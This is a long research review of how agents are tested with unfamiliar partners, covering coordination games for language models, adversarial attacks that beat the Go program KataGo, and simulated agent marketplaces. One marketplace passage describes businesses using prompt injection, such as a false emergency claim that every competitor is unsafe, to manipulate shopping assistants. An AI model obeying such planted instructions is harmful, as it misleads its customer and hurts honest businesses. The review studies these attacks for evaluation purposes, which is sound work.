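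The tester rarely knows the smallest difference in advance. Rowland and colleagues therefore designed a procedure that keeps a confidence interval for each payoff, plays more games only for comparisons that are still unclear, and stops when the relevant intervals no longer overlap. They tried it on results for ten simulated soccer-playing agents, which required 900 comparisons. The stricter versions used all 100,000 games allowed. Requiring more confidence sometimes produced more errors, because the procedure used most of its games on a few close comparisons and left too few for the rest.

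Rowland and colleagues also showed how to turn uncertainty about payoffs into a range for each ranking weight, which would help a buyer see when the order of the top agents is unsettled. They made only a preliminary attempt to use other matches to predict results for pairs that had never played. Even an exact ranking of ten agents covers only those ten. Playing more games within the pool can't show whether the order would hold with an eleventh, because that uncertainty comes from which partners were sampled.

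### A guarantee from training partners

Hoeffding's inequality requires partners that were not used in training, since an agent may have fitted itself to the ones it trained with. With PAC-Bayes bounds, a family of results from learning theory, the tester can use scores with training partners by adding a penalty for how much the agent has learned from them.

Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, derived such a bound for RILI, a method for robots that deal repeatedly with people who change their behavior. RILI estimates what the partner is doing now and the rule by which the partner changes between rounds. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and N training partners come at random from one population, then with probability at least 1 − δ

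population cost ≤ training cost + √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the robot's learned estimates of its partners have moved from the neutral starting assumption. The penalty increases with this divergence.

At 95% confidence, the penalty is at least 0.49 for 10 partners and 0.26 for 40, even if KL is zero. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 1,470 partners, roughly twice as many as Hoeffding's inequality requires when the partners are fresh. When fresh partners are easy to generate, as they are in simulation, testing with them is better.

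Parekh and Losey tested the bound in a chase around a circle. Each partner hides at a point on the circle and moves by its own fixed step after each round. The robot can't see the partner and must infer its position from rewards. The researchers trained RILI with 10, 20, 30 or 40 partners, froze it and tested it with 1,000 new ones. Its cost stayed below the bound in each case and fell as the number of training partners grew. This supports the bound but isn't a demanding test, because the cost is unlikely to exceed a bound this loose.

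They then asked people in an online survey how they would evade the robot, and turned the answers into four new rules. One was to move to the point directly opposite the robot. RILI and two rival methods did worse at first with partners that followed these rules. Over 1,000 rounds of further learning, RILI recovered almost to the level of a robot that was told the partner's strategy, while the rivals did not. This recovery is useful, but it falls outside the bound, which applies to a frozen robot and partners from the original population.

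Real people can also be less varied than a simulated population. In early trials of a similar game, participants always fled to the opposite side. The researchers wanted more diverse behavior, so they limited how far people could move. Their design therefore partly shaped how even this human population behaved.

### Why rational partners are not enough

Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, prove that an agent isn't guaranteed to succeed with an unfamiliar partner even if that partner is rational and cooperates well with its own kind. A tester who can't sample the population therefore can't get a guarantee from these assumptions instead.

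They study two players who repeat a game for a fixed number of rounds without knowing each other's payoffs, and make two assumptions about the population:

- Each member is consistent, meaning that whatever its partner does, it earns nearly as much as it would have by playing the best single action throughout, with its partner's moves held fixed.
- Any two members are compatible, meaning that they do nearly as well together as in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both.

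A population can satisfy both assumptions and still rely on a secret handshake. Its members use their first k moves to communicate their preferences, then play the equilibrium they have agreed on for those preferences. If a partner gets the handshake wrong, they switch to a cautious strategy that protects their own earnings. An equally rational outsider will usually fail because it cannot work out an arbitrary signal, such as those the 2023 contest's winners used.

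The outsider may be able to learn the handshake by watching members play each other, but the number of openings it needs to see grows exponentially with the length of the handshake. With two actions and a five-round handshake, there are 1,024 possible openings. If all are equally likely and the outsider has seen half of them, it fails about 48% of the time in Loftin and colleagues' construction.

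Loftin and colleagues also prove a positive result. The outsider can imitate a member for the first few rounds, long enough to reach a good joint pattern of play, and then commit to a strategy that also gives a consistent partner a good payoff when that partner plays its best reply. With two actions and two types of player, their formula requires about 56,000 observed games to bring the imitation error down to 0.1 if two rounds of imitation are enough, and about 614,000 if three are needed. For imitating all 100 rounds of a longer game, the number has more than 60 digits. These numbers are sufficient in the worst case, so an easier population might need far fewer games.

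Success here means that the partner does well, which is almost the reverse of Melting Pot's focal score. But the assumptions exclude some familiar cooperative agents. A tit-for-tat agent earns 30 from ten rounds with another like it. With the partner's moves held fixed, always defecting would have earned 50, so tit for tat is not consistent. The definition ignores the retaliation that defecting would have provoked. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so two agents that always defect meet both assumptions and count as cooperating successfully. The theorems are therefore a better guide to coordination problems than to social dilemmas.

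### Average partners and deliberate opponents

All the sampling guarantees apply only to partners who don't choose their behavior to exploit the agent, so they don't cover an opponent who studies the agent first, as opponents did with the Go program KataGo.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Trained with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting far stronger than the best human players. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

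The adversary loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Self-play training made KataGo superhuman but did not bring it close enough to an equilibrium strategy to protect it from this attack.

A test with sampled opponents would probably have missed the weakness. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals and amateurs used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. If one opponent in 10,000 exploited it, a test with 300 random opponents would miss it 97% of the time. The test would still estimate the average score well, since such a rare opponent hardly affects the average.

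But an opponent doesn't stay rare once people learn that its method works. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program over 90% of the time on a public server, without help from a computer. People have since used similar attacks against several other Go programs, but the trained adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs it had not trained against. Testing an agent with adversaries trained to beat a different one can therefore miss a weakness that a person could exploit.

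An agent that beats a known adversary can still lose to a new one, as attempts to defend KataGo show. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early and lose on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule that prevented this, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the protected version. They then found the ring attack by training a new adversary against that version.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the existing adversary had won none of 50 games against one of the new networks. If those games are treated as a random sample, the adversary's win rate was no more than about 6%. After further training against the improved networks, the adversary won 47% of 400 games with a slightly different form of the same attack, even though KataGo was searching much more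 deeply.

Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that far more training of this kind would eventually make exploiting KataGo take an impractical amount of computing power, and they acknowledged that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But their results show why a claim about deliberate opponents has to state how hard the tester searched for a weakness, including the computing power used and the tester's access to the agent. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is evidence only about attackers with similar resources. That evidence is stronger if the tester retrained the adversary after the last defense.

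For agents with partly shared interests, the lowest score against any partner is a poor measure of robustness. A partner that refuses every deal leaves even an excellent negotiator with nothing. A better test is to search for the partner with whom the agent falls furthest short of what another agent could have earned in its place. This separates partners the agent handles badly from partners no agent could have worked with.

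## Language-model agents with unfamiliar partners, 2025–2026

### What makes a language agent unfamiliar

Reinforcement learning agents from separate training runs are unfamiliar partners. Language-model agents that have never interacted are less clearly so, because their models learned from much of the same text and both agents may run on the same model. They can still differ in their scaffolds, instructions and stored memories.

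Shared text can give unfamiliar agents a convention they never agreed on. In one game Hayler and colleagues used, a player signals whether it holds card 1 or 2 by choosing action A or C. Either pairing of actions with cards earns 10 points if both players follow it, a mismatch can earn nothing, and a safe action earns 8 without any signaling. Programs written by five different models averaged 9.53 points with each other because nearly all matched A with 1 and C with 2. Older methods for zero-shot coordination can't use such labels, so they would choose the safe action and earn 8.

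However, agents that run on the same model can fail to coordinate with each other. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote programs for another signalling game, in which a right guess scores 10 and a wrong one scores −10. A program that played both roles averaged 9.17, but pairs of programs that the model had written separately averaged −7.50, based on only three pairs.

A new scaffold can also change how a partner plays. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had language models play Hanabi. OpenAI's o4-mini discarded cards only when the team had run out of hints under one set of instructions, but discarded more often under a more detailed set. A partner that had learned to interpret its discards under the first set would misread them under the second.

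Different models are usually less familiar partners than copies of one model. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) used a signalling game in which isolated models could coordinate only through the text they generated, and pairs of different models consistently did worse than pairs of the same model. Unfamiliarity is therefore a matter of degree, and evaluators should report whether the partners shared a model, scaffold, instructions or memory.

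### Building a background population

The simplest way to get unfamiliar co-players is to use different models. But the number of leading models is limited, and five or ten partners are too few to estimate how an agent would score with a whole population. Testers can also give one model many personas, which are written characters for it to play.

*PersonaArena* (2026) draws ten characters for each run from a bank of 1,000 profiles of people's occupations, personalities and life experiences. The model under test plays the protagonist and Qwen3-32B plays everyone else, so every model faces the same cast. But the characters Qwen3-32B plays may share its habits. Qwen3-32B is also one of the three judges that score the result, so it may favor behavior that suits its own characters.

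*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) tested how much variety personas add. Its games reward players either for giving the same answer or for giving different ones. The researchers built 50 personas from the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of real participants. The personas made the models behave more like people, but the models still did much worse than people when they had to give different answers. When two different models were paired, personas didn't help them give different answers and made them worse at giving the same one.

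Part of the problem may be that a model asked for one persona at a time keeps returning to similar ones. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) has the model write all the personas together, using a list of behaviors such as terseness, and then expand each description into instructions for playing that person. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite the program that produces the personas so that it would cover as many combinations of traits as possible. They aimed for coverage because methods that imitate the typical person miss rare people who matter.

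Such a population is good for finding failures, but an agent's average score across its personas doesn't estimate how the agent would do with a company's customers unless the tester weights each persona by how common that kind of customer is.

### When the test is in the training data

A scenario published online may end up in a model's training data, and it is then no longer held out. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) cites a comparison in which some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on newly written mathematics problems than on a well-known public set of similar problems.

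A model playing a game with other agents may have learned the game's usual outcome from its training data, rather than a correct answer. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) raises this objection to experiments in which groups of models settle on a shared convention. One of its tests is whether a model can identify the game as a coordination game and predict that everyone will converge. If it can, the group's behavior could come from recall rather than from the interaction.

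Testers can look for memorized material directly. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) gave models shuffled images from the first level of *Super Mario Bros* and asked them to restore the order. A few did moderately well, but scores on this task didn't correlate with how well models played, so memory probably didn't explain the ranking. Testers can also generate new scenarios for each test, as *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (2025) does, while also giving the players different information. Large generated sets also reveal patterns that small fixed ones miss, according to *Framing the Game* (2025), which found that rewording the same prisoner's dilemma strongly affects what models choose.

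New scenarios don't make a co-player unfamiliar if the model being tested has already trained on that co-player's games. Ramesh and colleagues published 1,520 Hanabi games by language models, and another 560 with a rating for every possible move, specifically for training. Training on the rated moves raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score by 7.5 points, or 156%. The researchers tested it on newly shuffled decks, so it hadn't memorized the deals. But o3 will no longer be an unfamiliar partner for any future model trained on these records, because they show how o3 plays.

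### The cat and dog game

The Oxford study by Hayler and colleagues is the most direct test of whether language agents can cope without a shared convention. Most of its nine main games isolate a single difficulty. In one, two players have to pass each other in a narrow tunnel, a problem the researchers took from a video of two Waymo cars that each kept waiting for the other.

They analyzed one game in most detail. Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. Alice has three main options:

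- turn a light on or leave it off, which costs nothing but has no agreed meaning
- remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal, which costs 5
- end the game for a reward of 1

Bob then guesses, for +10 or −10, or declines for 0.5. All rewards are shared. If Alice signals with the light, Bob guesses, and they interpret the light the same way with probability c, they expect

10c − 10(1 − c) = 20c − 10

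Removing the wall always earns 10 − 5 = 5, so signalling is better only if c is above 3/4. For strangers with no reason to prefer either code, c is 1/2 and signalling earns 0 on average.

The researchers used two simple scaffolds. A text agent reads the situation and chooses a move on each of its turns. A code agent reads the rules once and writes a program for both roles. In the prompts, the researchers told agents that they would play with independently built partners and should aim for a high score with them. Five models wrote programs: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2.

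| Programs playing together | Average score |
|---|---|
| One program in both roles | 9.75 |
| Two programs by the same model | 2.41 |
| Programs by different models | −0.51 |

Only the first of these scores beats the safe option, and it comes from a program playing itself. Many programs used alphabetical order to choose a code, which had worked with the cards but was ambiguous here. Some put "on" before "off", while others treated off as 0 and on as 1. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but the order would be reversed in German.

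Text agents had similar trouble, even when playing with copies of themselves. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 over 100 games and failed outright in 53 of them. GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50. Both models failed often in seven of the nine games used to compare them.

Hayler and colleagues name two main causes: agents don't understand the coordination problem well, especially the lack of a shared convention, and they reason poorly about what their partner will believe. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro recognized that the meaning of the light was arbitrary, then decided that "on" would naturally mean cat, while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that it would naturally mean dog. The experiments can't separate the two causes. The agents were also reluctant to pay 5 to remove the wall, which suggests that some of them saw the risk and took it anyway.

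Text agents did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2's rate of removing the wall fell from about 75% to about 5%. In the remaining cases it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light carried no information about the animal.

More capable models weren't reliably better at removing the wall. The small Qwen3-14B usually removed it, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking didn't. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5's removal rate rose from 0% to 74%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rose only from 6% to 11%, well below that of the older GPT-5.2.

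### Coordination-friendly definitions

The study's remedy is a coordination-friendly definition, a short text that independent developers would all add to their agents' instructions. Under the handwritten version, an agent must avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. It has to check whether a different signal would have worked just as well, and whether two players in identical positions could swap roles.

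With this text, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 scored 5.00 in the cat and dog game and never failed. In a later test with four models, all 16 pairings of the models as Alice and Bob scored 5.00. The same pairings had averaged 3.3 without help and 4.3 with worked examples from other games. These averages are rough because each pairing played only five games.

Part of this benefit needs no agreement between developers. An Alice that removes the wall will score 5 with any Bob that can name the animal in front of him. A cautious Bob can do less, because he can only decline to guess when Alice uses the light.

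But the definition works here by avoiding the need for a convention, and agents do worse with it when they have time to form one. In a ten-round version of the game, Grok averaged 95.8 without the definition and 50.0 with it, because it took the safe option every round. Scores for programs written by different models also fell from 9.53 to 7.10 in the card game that they had solved using alphabetical order. Hayler and colleagues consider too little coordination better than too much, which is sensible when a failure could mean a car crash but less so when it would only mean sending a second email.

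They also had a language model search for a better definition. By the definition it found, agents should prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. It is about a third as long as the handwritten text and gave Grok better scores as a text agent, although the search had used only code agents. The gains were modest for programs by different models. Neither definition improved text agents' scores in a small version of Hanabi, so the evidence for this remedy comes mostly from very simple games.

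### Three agents in a survival world

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer interactions. In its benchmark, ALEM, three agents explore, mine, trade, build and fight for up to 10,000 steps. Some tasks require several agents to act on the same object at the same time. In others, one agent starts a job and another must finish it within a few steps.

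ALEM is based on Craftax, a game that models may know from training. To make this knowledge less useful, the software chooses in each episode which objects need teamwork and how many agents each one needs. When given the full Craftax rules but not the teamwork rules, one model, Gemma 4 31B, earned 0.7% of the available coordination reward, compared with 8.8% when given both.

They tested 13 models in teams of three copies. These are some of the results on the hardest setting, as percentages of the maximum reward:

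| Team | Ordinary tasks | Coordinated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| Average of the 13 models | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| Reinforcement learning agents, a billion training steps | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| Three of the researchers | 24.4 | 18.9 |

GPT-5.4 was the second-best model at ordinary tasks but did worse than much smaller models at coordinated ones. Testing the agent alone would not have revealed this weakness. Gemini matched agents that had trained in this world for a billion steps, although it had never trained there itself.

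The human team is a weak reference point. The researchers played only one session in this setting, and they knew the game and each other. They completed only 455 steps in two hours, so they might have scored much higher with more time.

Removing parts of the scaffold showed what the two strongest models of their kind relied on:

| Coordination reward (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
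| Full scaffold | 17.5 | 8.8 |
| No messages between agents | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| No private notes | 13.1 | 8.6 |
| Reasoning reduced (Gemini) or off (Gemma) | 9.7 | 5.5 |

Messages had the largest effect, but they had much less effect on ordinary tasks, so they weren't simply giving the models more space to reason. Gemini used 36% of its messages to agree on timing, compared with 22% for Gemma. Gemini's private notes also contained ordered plans about twice as often as Gemma's, which may be why removing the notes lowered its performance more. Reducing reasoning lowered both models' scores on ordinary tasks as well.

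The researchers then tested six teams that each mixed three models. They compared each team's scores with the average its three models had earned when each worked only with copies of itself. All six mixed teams earned less coordination reward than this average, by 3.3 percentage points overall, but five of them earned more from ordinary tasks.

A weak member can't be the whole explanation for a mixed team's low score, though one might hurt performance on any task that needs everyone. Gemini and two Gemma models each scored at least 8.8% with their own copies but only 5.0% together, and the same three scored 8.6% when they swapped roles. Tessera and colleagues suggest that different models may have trouble aligning their messages and plans. This evidence is early, because there were only six teams with ten or twenty episodes each, and several models appeared repeatedly.

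### A mixed team in Hanabi

Ramesh and colleagues got a more encouraging result in Hanabi. They tested 17 models in teams of two to five copies of the same model, with ten games for each team size and three scaffolds. Watson provides the basic state of the game. Sherlock adds strategy advice and the game software's deductions about each card. With Mycroft, agents must make and record these deductions themselves.

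The best models averaged 15 to 18 points out of 25 with Sherlock, below the 18 to 23 that experienced human players score. Most lost points when they had to keep their own records, with drops of about 1.2 for o3 and 3.7 for o4-mini.

For the mixed teams, the researchers used Mycroft and put one copy of Grok-3-mini among copies of o4-mini. Teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points, teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. By contrast, in Hu and colleagues' earlier experiments with reinforcement learning agents, cross-play scores fell far below self-play scores.

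One pair of models can't establish the general pattern claimed in the study's summary, that cross-play "scales smoothly with model capability", and the researchers elsewhere call the evidence preliminary. All the players also used the same scaffold, so they differed only in the model.

The scoring is also lenient: a team that loses all its lives keeps its points, whereas most earlier work on zero-shot coordination gives it zero, as Hayler and colleagues point out. A team with 12 points that loses its last life by misreading a hint scores 12 instead of 0, so the score understates the damage that a misunderstanding between unfamiliar partners can do.

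### Copies that cannot talk

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in one-round games without communication, with each model playing only with copies of itself. They told each agent that the others ran the same model. They also rotated the action labels so that a habit of picking the first option wouldn't be mistaken for coordination.

Their score compares the players' combined payoff, a, with three others: N for the worst symmetric equilibrium, O for the best possible outcome and W for the worst. It is

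(a − N)/(O − N) if a is at least N, and (a − N)/(N − W) otherwise

In the stag hunt described earlier, the equilibrium N is both players hunting hare, which earns them a combined 4 points. If both hunt stag, they earn a combined 8 points and score 1. If one hunts stag and the other hunts hare, they earn a combined 2 points and score −1.

Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best possible outcome in five of the seven types of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna came close in four. Smaller open-weight models did reasonably well when both players gained by choosing the same action. When the players had to choose different actions, several of these models scored below −0.5 because both copies of the model reasoned to the same choice. Model size didn't predict the results.

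To save money, the researchers tested only the 11 downloadable models in games where four to six players were split into two teams. When there were three actions to choose from, most of these models scored below the equilibrium in nearly every type of game. Identical robots deployed as a group may therefore not divide up the work without communicating.

The study compares scores with an equilibrium, not with the scores of the same models playing without knowing about the copies, so it doesn't show that this knowledge helped. Hayler and colleagues did make that comparison in the cat and dog game, and the models did worse with the information.

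### How far the tasks explain the disagreement

These last two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Copies that only need to pick the same action benefit from thinking alike. In the cat and dog game, Alice and Bob have different roles, and Alice's signal has to change with the animal. If every copy playing Alice always turns the light on, their behavior is consistent, but the copies playing Bob learn nothing about the animal from the light.

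The apparent conflict between ALEM and Hanabi comes largely from what the researchers measured. Hanabi's single score combines coordination with each player's skill at remembering and deducing, while ALEM reports the two separately. In total reward, five of ALEM's six mixed teams scored between a team of only their weakest model and a team of only their strongest, as the mixed teams did in Hanabi. The sixth scored about the same as its weakest model's team.

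A mixed team can score between two models' scores and still fall below their average, so the choice of baseline also matters. In Hanabi, mixing models doesn't seem to have lowered scores below the average. Replacing one o4-mini player in a team of five with Grok-3-mini raised the score by about 1.7 points, while a simple weighted average would predict a gain of only 0.7 if the gap between the models was the same at that team size as overall.

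The games also differ in how much they depend on a convention. A Hanabi hint about red cards truthfully identifies the red cards, even if the players disagree about what else it implies. Hanabi players also take turns, so they don't have to act at the same time, and they can recover from a mistake. In the light-bulb game, the bulb has no literal meaning and there is no second round. In Hayler and colleagues' smaller Hanabi, where players have one life and score zero if they lose it, mismatched conventions caused most failures. One player would assume that its partner hinted only at cards worth playing, when the partner followed no such rule.

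These differences don't explain everything, since agents in ALEM could talk and had thousands of steps to adjust, yet mixed teams still earned less coordination reward. The studies also used different models, and the Hanabi result might not hold for another pair. Separating the effect of the task from that of the partners would require testing the same pairs of models in all of these games.

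## Simulated markets of trading agents, 2025–2026

### Random traders in an orderly market

A market can work well even if its traders are incompetent. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder showed this in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), using programs that chose prices at random. The programs traded in a double auction, where buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade occurs when a bid reaches an ask. Efficiency means the traders' total gain as a share of the largest gain possible. When a rule kept the programs from trading at a loss, efficiency came close to 100%, about as high as with human traders. Without that rule, efficiency was lower and prices never settled.

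A small example shows how one rule can do this. Two buyers value an item at $10 and $4, and two sellers have costs of $2 and $8. The largest possible gain is $8, which requires the $10 buyer to buy from the $2 seller and the other two not to trade. Suppose buyers and sellers meet in random pairs, name random prices between $0 and $10, and trade whenever the bid is at least as high as the ask, continuing until nobody left can trade.

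If traders may name any price, all four eventually trade, and the total gain is (10 + 4) − (2 + 8) = $4, an efficiency of 50%. If no buyer may bid above its value and no seller may ask below its cost, the $10 buyer and the $2 seller agree in 40% of their meetings, compared with 10% for the $10 buyer and the $8 seller, and about 6% for the $4 buyer and the $2 seller. The best trade therefore happens first about 71% of the time, which gives the full $8. Otherwise the total is $4. Average efficiency rises to about 86%, even though the traders still choose their prices blindly.

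An efficient market of language agents is therefore weak evidence that the agents are good traders. The tester needs to know how well random or very simple traders would have done under the same rules. Random agents in Melting Pot similarly showed that some respectable scores required no skill. For the same reason, a bad market may be easier to fix by changing the rules than by changing the agents.

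### Sandbox economies

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a market in which AI agents trade with each other, and describes such economies along two dimensions, origin and permeability. People may design the economy, or it may emerge unplanned as more agents start to deal with each other. Permeability is how easily money and its effects pass between the agents' economy and the human one. A crash spreads to the human economy if agents trade with their owners' bank accounts, but not if they can trade only in credits that nobody can exchange for money.

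Tomašev and colleagues argue that current trends are leading to a very large, unplanned and highly permeable agent economy. They expect it to allow new kinds of coordination but also to bring risks such as instability and greater inequality, so they want people to design agent markets deliberately and in advance.

The markets that researchers have tested so far were all deliberately designed, and most are completely sealed off from the real economy. The exceptions are two small experiments at the AI company Anthropic, in which employees handed over their own belongings. Testers can therefore compare rules and agents safely, but the economy that Tomašev and colleagues worry about would have no one designing its rules.

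### How Magentic Marketplace works

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a sealed market where assistant agents shop for customers and service agents represent businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The assistants don't know at first which business can meet a request or at what price, and the service agents don't know the customers' budgets, so they have to find out by talking.

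An agent registers with a central server, requests the list of available actions, and then acts. The five actions are searching, sending a text message, proposing an order, sending a payment, and collecting new messages. Only assistants can search and pay, and only service agents can propose orders. Because agents look up the list while the market is running, researchers can add refunds or reviews without rewriting existing agents.

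The researchers generated all the customers and businesses. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating or live music. Some businesses sell the right dishes but lack the extras. The smaller version has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

The market's main measure is consumer welfare, the sum of all the customers' utilities. For customer i and transaction j, utility is

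U = V × F − P

P is the price paid. F is 1 if the order includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. V is the value of having the request met, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the desired items.

Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas that costs $11 on average, from a restaurant with live music. V is then $22. If the assistant pays $10 at a restaurant with live music, utility is 22 − 10 = $12. If it pays $10 at a restaurant without music, utility is −$10. Choosing a restaurant without music therefore lowers utility by $22, while finding one that charges $2 less raises it by only $2. As a result, the measure mostly rewards assistants for checking that a business fits the request and gives little weight to bargaining.

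Consumer welfare also leaves out the businesses. If a restaurant's revenue P is added to the customer's utility, the price cancels out and only V × F remains. A better match raises this total, but consumer welfare also rises when a price cut just moves money from restaurants to customers.

### Search, first offers and manipulation

Bansal and colleagues compared the agents with simple rules for choosing among businesses that sell the right items. One rule picks at random, another picks the cheapest business without information about the extras, and a third picks at random among businesses that have the extras. Picking the cheapest business that meets every requirement sets the upper limit.

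When assistants had to write their own search queries and page through lists of ten results, leading commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the first two rules. When the researchers gave each assistant the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the upper limit. Much of these two models' shortfall therefore came from search rather than from how they talked to businesses and chose among them.

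A model's size and reputation only roughly predicted its performance. The open-weight GPT-OSS-20b did better than GPT-4o in the restaurant market with both kinds of search. Qwen3-14b did badly even with perfect search. In the runs the researchers read, it sometimes stopped before paying and sometimes bought from several businesses with no clear reason for choosing them.

When the researchers increased the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market, consumer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate its ability. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results.

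Part of the explanation is probably that all the models strongly favored the first proposal they received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this gave a fast response 10 to 30 times the advantage of a good offer. Suppose an assistant accepts the first proposal to arrive, and all businesses respond equally fast. If it writes to three restaurants that all fit the request, it will always choose one that fits, but if it writes to thirty, of which three fit, it will choose one that doesn't fit nine times out of ten.

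This bias would also give a restaurant that wants more orders a reason to make its agent reply faster, even if the offer is worse. A test that gave one assistant a fixed set of offers could reveal the bias, but not what happens once businesses have adapted to it.

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether dishonest businesses could win customers by manipulating the assistants. Some false descriptions used ordinary sales tricks, such as invented awards, fabricated reviews, and warnings about food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Others used prompt injection, which places instructions in text that the assistant should treat only as information. The strongest version claimed there was an emergency and every competitor was unsafe to contact. The researchers found vulnerabilities across models. In a market, such a weakness harms honest businesses as well as the customer whose agent was fooled.

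### Stronger and weaker agents in Project Deal

Unlike the market studied by Bansal and colleagues, the one described in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had real customers, who could be asked whether the agents had understood what they wanted. In December 2025, the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees in the San Francisco office about what they wanted to sell and buy, their prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each employee got a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the office messaging system, and nobody could intervene once trading began.

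Anthropic ran four parallel markets with the same employees and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real, and the employees didn't learn which one until the end. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

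Because most things about a person stayed the same from one market to the next, Anthropic could estimate what the model itself contributed:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
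| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a 7-point scale | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

These price differences are substantial given that the median price was $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, but a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

Most of the price advantage disappears if everybody has the better model. In a deal between two Opus agents, the seller's extra $2.68 and the buyer's saving of $2.45 nearly cancel out, so the price should be only about $0.23 higher than between two Haiku agents. Each participant still has a reason to want the stronger model.

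The extra deals may have benefited the group as a whole, or Opus agents may have taken deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. The four markets produced 782 deals in total. The real, all-Opus market had 186 of them, so the three practice markets averaged about 199 each. There is no sign here that stronger agents increase the total amount of trade, but four markets are too few to rule it out. Stronger agents may also have matched people with things they liked more, which neither prices nor the number of deals would show.

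The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. Twenty-eight employees had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred the results of their Opus market and 11 those of their Haiku market, a split that could easily be chance. They also rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Someone whose bike sold for $38 can't know that another agent would have got $65. A company therefore can't rely on customer satisfaction to find out that its agent negotiates badly. It would have to rerun the same market with a different model.

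How employees told their agents to negotiate made less difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had set asking prices about $26 higher on average. Aggressive buyers did not pay less, but the experiment was too small to show that instructions have no effect. Aggressive instructions raised the chance of a sale by an estimated 5.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant but was almost as large as the estimated effect of having Opus.

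The participants were also volunteers who worked together, and some wanted above all to be nice to their colleagues. Anthropic acknowledges that the market wasn't especially competitive or adversarial.

### Project Swap and the limits of a short chat

In Project Deal, one employee's agent judged his taste accurately but did not know he already owned a particular snowboard, and bought him an identical one. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel published in September, measured how much agents lose by knowing too little about their owners.

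Employees in six offices each brought a book they wanted to give away. Each had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read, then sent an agent to swap books with the other agents. To check how well the agents matched their preferences, participants also ranked ten books. The agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs.

An agent typically put about 27 of the 45 possible pairs of ten books in the right order, compared with the 22 or 23 expected by chance. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation. An agent choosing between two books would still pick the wrong one about four times in ten, so it could negotiate perfectly and yet trade away a book for one its owner liked less. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because of what agents didn't know about people, and less because of how they traded.

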